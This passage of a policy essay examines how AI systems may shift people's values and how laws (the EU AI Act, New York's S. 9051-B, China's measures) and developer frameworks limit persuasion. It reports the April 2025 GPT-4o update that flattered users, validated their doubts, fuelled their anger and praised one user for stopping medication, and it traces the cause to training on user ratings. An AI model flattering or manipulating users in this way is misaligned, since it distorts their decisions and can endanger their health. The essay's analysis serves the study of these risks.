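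1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by making them much less able to take an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

National authorities enforce the ban, and the fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company can break the rule without meaning to manipulate anyone, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out.

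The third condition sets a baseline, so a regulator has to work out what the person would have decided without the AI. This is easier for one decision than for ten years of value change, and it limits what the ban can reach. The writing assistants whose bias most users missed came close to what the Act means by manipulation, but they only shifted attitudes in a survey, and nobody took a harmful decision. A chatbot could influence someone to revise fifteen values in a year without meeting the fourth condition. Ordinary persuasion also remains legal. The European Commission's guidelines describe even personalised advertising as "not inherently manipulative", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

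China's measures contain a similar ban on psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions. They also forbid providers to cater to users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, or to design services to replace users' social lives. These last two rules probably bear on the piecemeal condition more than the drafters intended, because protecting users' friendships also protects the outside check that friends provide on their values.

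New York has the most detailed rules on technique. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It protects only minors, but it covers general chatbots as well as companion chatbots, according to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026). A chatbot may not flatter a minor, make emotional appeals to her or present anything as its own opinion, even if she asks for one. It also may not use personal matters she mentioned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

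Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several of these categories are broad or undefined (*New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids*, 2026). If a fifteen-year-old asks whether it was wrong to read her sister's diary, the chatbot may presumably explain why people value privacy, but "I think you should apologise" looks like a personal opinion. The Business Council, a lobby group, objected that an earlier version of the bill would in effect ban minors from useful tools (*S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*).

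The ban on opinions also targets influence that is easiest to resist. A teenager who hears "I think you should apologise" knows that the chatbot is taking a side, and she can argue. The models that Rahman and colleagues tested had instructions not to recommend anything, but they still shifted adults' priorities. New York's law would not restrict such influence unless it involved flattery or another forbidden feature.

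### Limits on capability

AI developers also have policies for models that become dangerously capable. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four capabilities to track. A model would have reached the "high" level if its content was about as persuasive as that of a country's most effective politicians, writers or filmmakers. OpenAI would then have had to reduce the risk before releasing the model.

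In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said it would address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. AI's success against elite debaters a year later might well have counted as evidence of a high level of persuasion under the old framework, although it came in short paid conversations rather than an election campaign.

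Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and so cause severe harm on a large scale. DeepMind itself judges whether a model has reached it. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be risky but left them out, saying that nobody understood the capability well enough. The policy's 2026 rewrite concentrates on other dangers, such as biological weapons and automated AI research.

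OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks.

All these thresholds apply only to large effects that cause severe harm. A model that shifted each of a person's twenty values slightly over two years could pass every such test. A test of the piecemeal condition would have to count how many values a model shifts over months of ordinary use.

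### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, which it published in January 2026. The constitution allows Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. Claude should be wary of promoting its own views and should help people reason for themselves. Anthropic explains that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them all towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The constitution also suggests that Claude test for manipulation by asking whether it would be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them.

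Of these rules, the constitution's treatment of conventional norms most resembles Neurath's boat, because Claude should test a new moral idea against a large body of values that it leaves in place. Claude may reach new and controversial conclusions when it discusses ethics, but it should keep a very strong default of acting in conventional, expected ways. If its reasoning seriously conflicts with values that most people share, such as opposition to lying and exploitation, it should suspect the reasoning, however convincing each step looks.

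This restrains the AI's values directly but users' values only indirectly. Claude could respect every convention and still help a user rethink her religion, marriage and politics in the same month if she asked it to.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The first version, from May 2024, had a rule headed "Don't try to change anyone's mind", illustrated by a user who believed that the Earth was flat. OpenAI replaced the rule in February 2025. Under later versions, models should seek the truth with the user, and should not flatter her or steer her towards an agenda of their own, for instance by leaving out inconvenient viewpoints. Models may write general political arguments but may not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate their politics. On moral questions, models should usually describe the main views fairly, but they should plainly call serious violations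 of human rights wrong.

Neither document sets a numerical limit, and each company enforces its own document. A developer can sincerely follow such rules and still produce a model that behaves differently, as OpenAI found in April 2025, because training rewards the model for what people like as well as for what the document recommends.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A behavioural update, which changes how an AI system already in use behaves, can reach every user within days. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people. According to OpenAI, it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking medication.

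OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that the update had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model flatter users, the same problem as in the earlier example of the quarrelling family.

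*Risks from AI persuasion* had advised developers years earlier not to train models on naive customer feedback, because the models would learn to tell people what they want to hear. Some of OpenAI's own expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but the formal tests looked good and the few users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured flattery.

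OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when metrics looked good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also promised to let some users volunteer to try updates early, to announce even subtle updates, and to explain their known limitations.

Flattery tells the pacifist and the general that they are both right, so it doesn't push everybody in the same direction. An influence limit based on averages might have registered nothing in those four days. But everyone who used the model lost an adviser that might disagree with them, and people who were revising several values at the time would have needed one most.

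### When GPT-4o retired

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested that they had lost a friend or a creative partner, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice. Users organised petitions and posted farewells. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could mean several hundred thousand people.

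For these users, the withdrawal was itself a sudden change in something they relied on. People's attachment to a system is a reason to withdraw it gently, but it is poor evidence that the system is good for them, so it doesn't show that OpenAI should have kept the model. Critics thought GPT-4o was too agreeable even after OpenAI removed the flattering update, and many users missed its warmth.

### Staged release, notice and rollback

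Staged release means giving an update to a few users first and to the rest later. Besides limiting the damage, it provides a comparison group while some people still have the old version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift in opinion by the usual statistical standard, a developer needs roughly

people in each group = 16 × (standard deviation / shift)²

If opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 27 points, as assumed earlier, detecting a shift of one point takes about 12,000 people in each group. Detecting a tenth of a point takes about 1.2 million. If each group contained one per cent of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, it would have 12 million people, enough to detect the smaller shift even if only one in ten answered a questionnaire.

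Finding enough time for testing is harder. A week-long trial can detect rudeness or flattery but not an effect that builds up over a year, and it detects only what the developer measures. In April 2025, OpenAI measured whether people liked the update and found that they did.

Staged release by itself also doesn't reduce the number of values that are unsettled at once. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. If each had shifted one value in its users, which nobody has shown, the earlier example would give fifteen unsettled values at that pace. If OpenAI had held every update back for six months, five a year would still have arrived, and the number would still have risen to fifteen, six months later. To reduce it, a developer has to release fewer value-shifting updates or reject some after the trial. Staging does make people change at different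 times, so some of a person's friends still have the old version when she gets the new one.

Developers can easily give advance notice, which lets people save conversations, choose another model or postpone an important decision. The two weeks' notice in 2026 at least spared users the kind of surprise they had the previous August. But people can't test a change in behaviour they haven't yet seen. They would learn almost nothing from a notice that mentions "improved personality", and explicit warnings did not prevent the shift in the writing-assistant experiments.

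Rollback is the fastest remedy once someone has found a fault. It also helps engineers locate the cause, because they can restore part of an update and see whether the problem returns. Rollback requires developers to keep the old version, and Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the models it has released publicly for as long as the company exists. But rollback changes only the model. If a man had left his wife on GPT-4o's advice during those four days in April, rolling back the update would not have undone his decision. Rollback is therefore most useful early, when few people have acted on what the system told them, and staged release helps keep that number small.

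Lawmakers have begun to regulate updates. From July 2027, operators in California must assess the risks to children before releasing a "substantial modification", defined as an update that materially changes what a companion chatbot does or how well it does it. They will also need an independent audit before any modification that increases those risks, in addition to regular audits that start by 2029 for existing services. China requires a safety assessment when new technology brings a major change to a human-like service. Its providers must also tell users before ending a service, but the measures set no minimum notice period. None of these rules requires a staged release or an assessment of whether an update would shift people's values. Delaying updates also has a drawback, since in the DeepMind model people kept up with a changing world better when their assistants updated faster.

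### Free speech and useful persuasion

Persuasion is a large part of what freedom of expression protects. American courts apply this protection strictly, even when the audience is young, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children. It is unclear how far the protection extends to chatbots. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a companion chatbot's output as protected speech.

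Limits on time, memory or the pace of updates are fairly easy to defend because they apply regardless of the content of a chatbot's replies. New York's ban on opinions is harder to defend because it depends on that content. A cap on value change would be even harder to defend, because enforcing it would require records of what people believed before and after they talked with an AI system. A government that kept such records would threaten free thought more than most chatbots do.

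Limits can also block persuasion that does people good. Conversations with GPT-4 weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and AI systems increased donations to Save the Children. A two-hour limit applies equally to such conversations and to flattery. Rules on technique are in principle better at separating the two because they leave honest argument alone, but honest argument is often hard to tell from dishonest argument, as the success of false claims in the British experiments suggests.

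Those experiments also suggest holding AI to human speed and length, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, though no regulator seems to have tried this. A chatbot that discussed contested moral questions at that pace could still make every argument it makes now, but users would have time to compare each one with what they already believe. Users might find the pace maddening, and developers would have to decide which questions count as contested.

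### Rivals, existing views and who sets the pace

A developer that makes its model less persuasive or less flattering may lose users to a rival. This worry is realistic, because the people who tried the April 2025 update in advance liked it. A law can bind every company in its market, but it won't cover some systems. Latham & Watkins thinks China's measures probably don't apply to providers abroad, and nobody can easily impose a daily limit on a model that people run on their own computers.

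Limits that only some developers follow can still help. A system mainly influences the people who use it and those they talk to. If nine people in ten use restrained systems, they can notice that the tenth has changed and tell him so. This no longer holds if the unrestrained system is so pleasant that most people switch to it.

Another objection is that limits favour the values people already hold, or those of whoever writes the rules. China's measures do this explicitly by forbidding human-like services to generate content that violates "socialist core values" and requiring training data to conform to them. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compared a draft of the measures with the laws of New York and California. According to Xin, American lawmakers treat AI as a neutral tool and mostly leave users to decide what relationship they want with it, while China builds values into the system. New York's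 latest law fits this description of the American approach less well than the earlier laws did, because it lists forbidden features.

Neutral-sounding rules can favour existing views too. *Risks from AI persuasion* warns that even a careful attempt to make AI truthful would probably lock in some of our present biases, because people have to decide what counts as true. If a British company had written the Model Spec's rule on moral questions in 1750, it might have treated slavery as a subject on which reasonable people disagree. Anthropic's answer is that Claude may explore an unpopular conclusion but should not act on it alone. An eighteenth-century Claude could then have made the case for abolition to anyone who asked, but it would have been slow to raise the subject with a slave trader who wanted help with his accounts.

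Somebody also has to choose the pace. Companies know most about their own systems, but they earn money when people keep using them. Governments can impose limits on companies, though officials may want to slow criticism of themselves and speed up praise. Users could choose for themselves, for example by staying on an old version for a year. This would let cautious people delay changes, and there would always be a group to compare with users of newer versions. But the users who most need a less flattering model may be the least likely to ask for one. OpenAI surveyed about a thousand people around the world in 2025 on how its models should behave and adjusted the Model Spec in response. A wider panel of this kind could help set the pace of updates. It would work better if it included people who rarely use AI, who may later be too few to survey.
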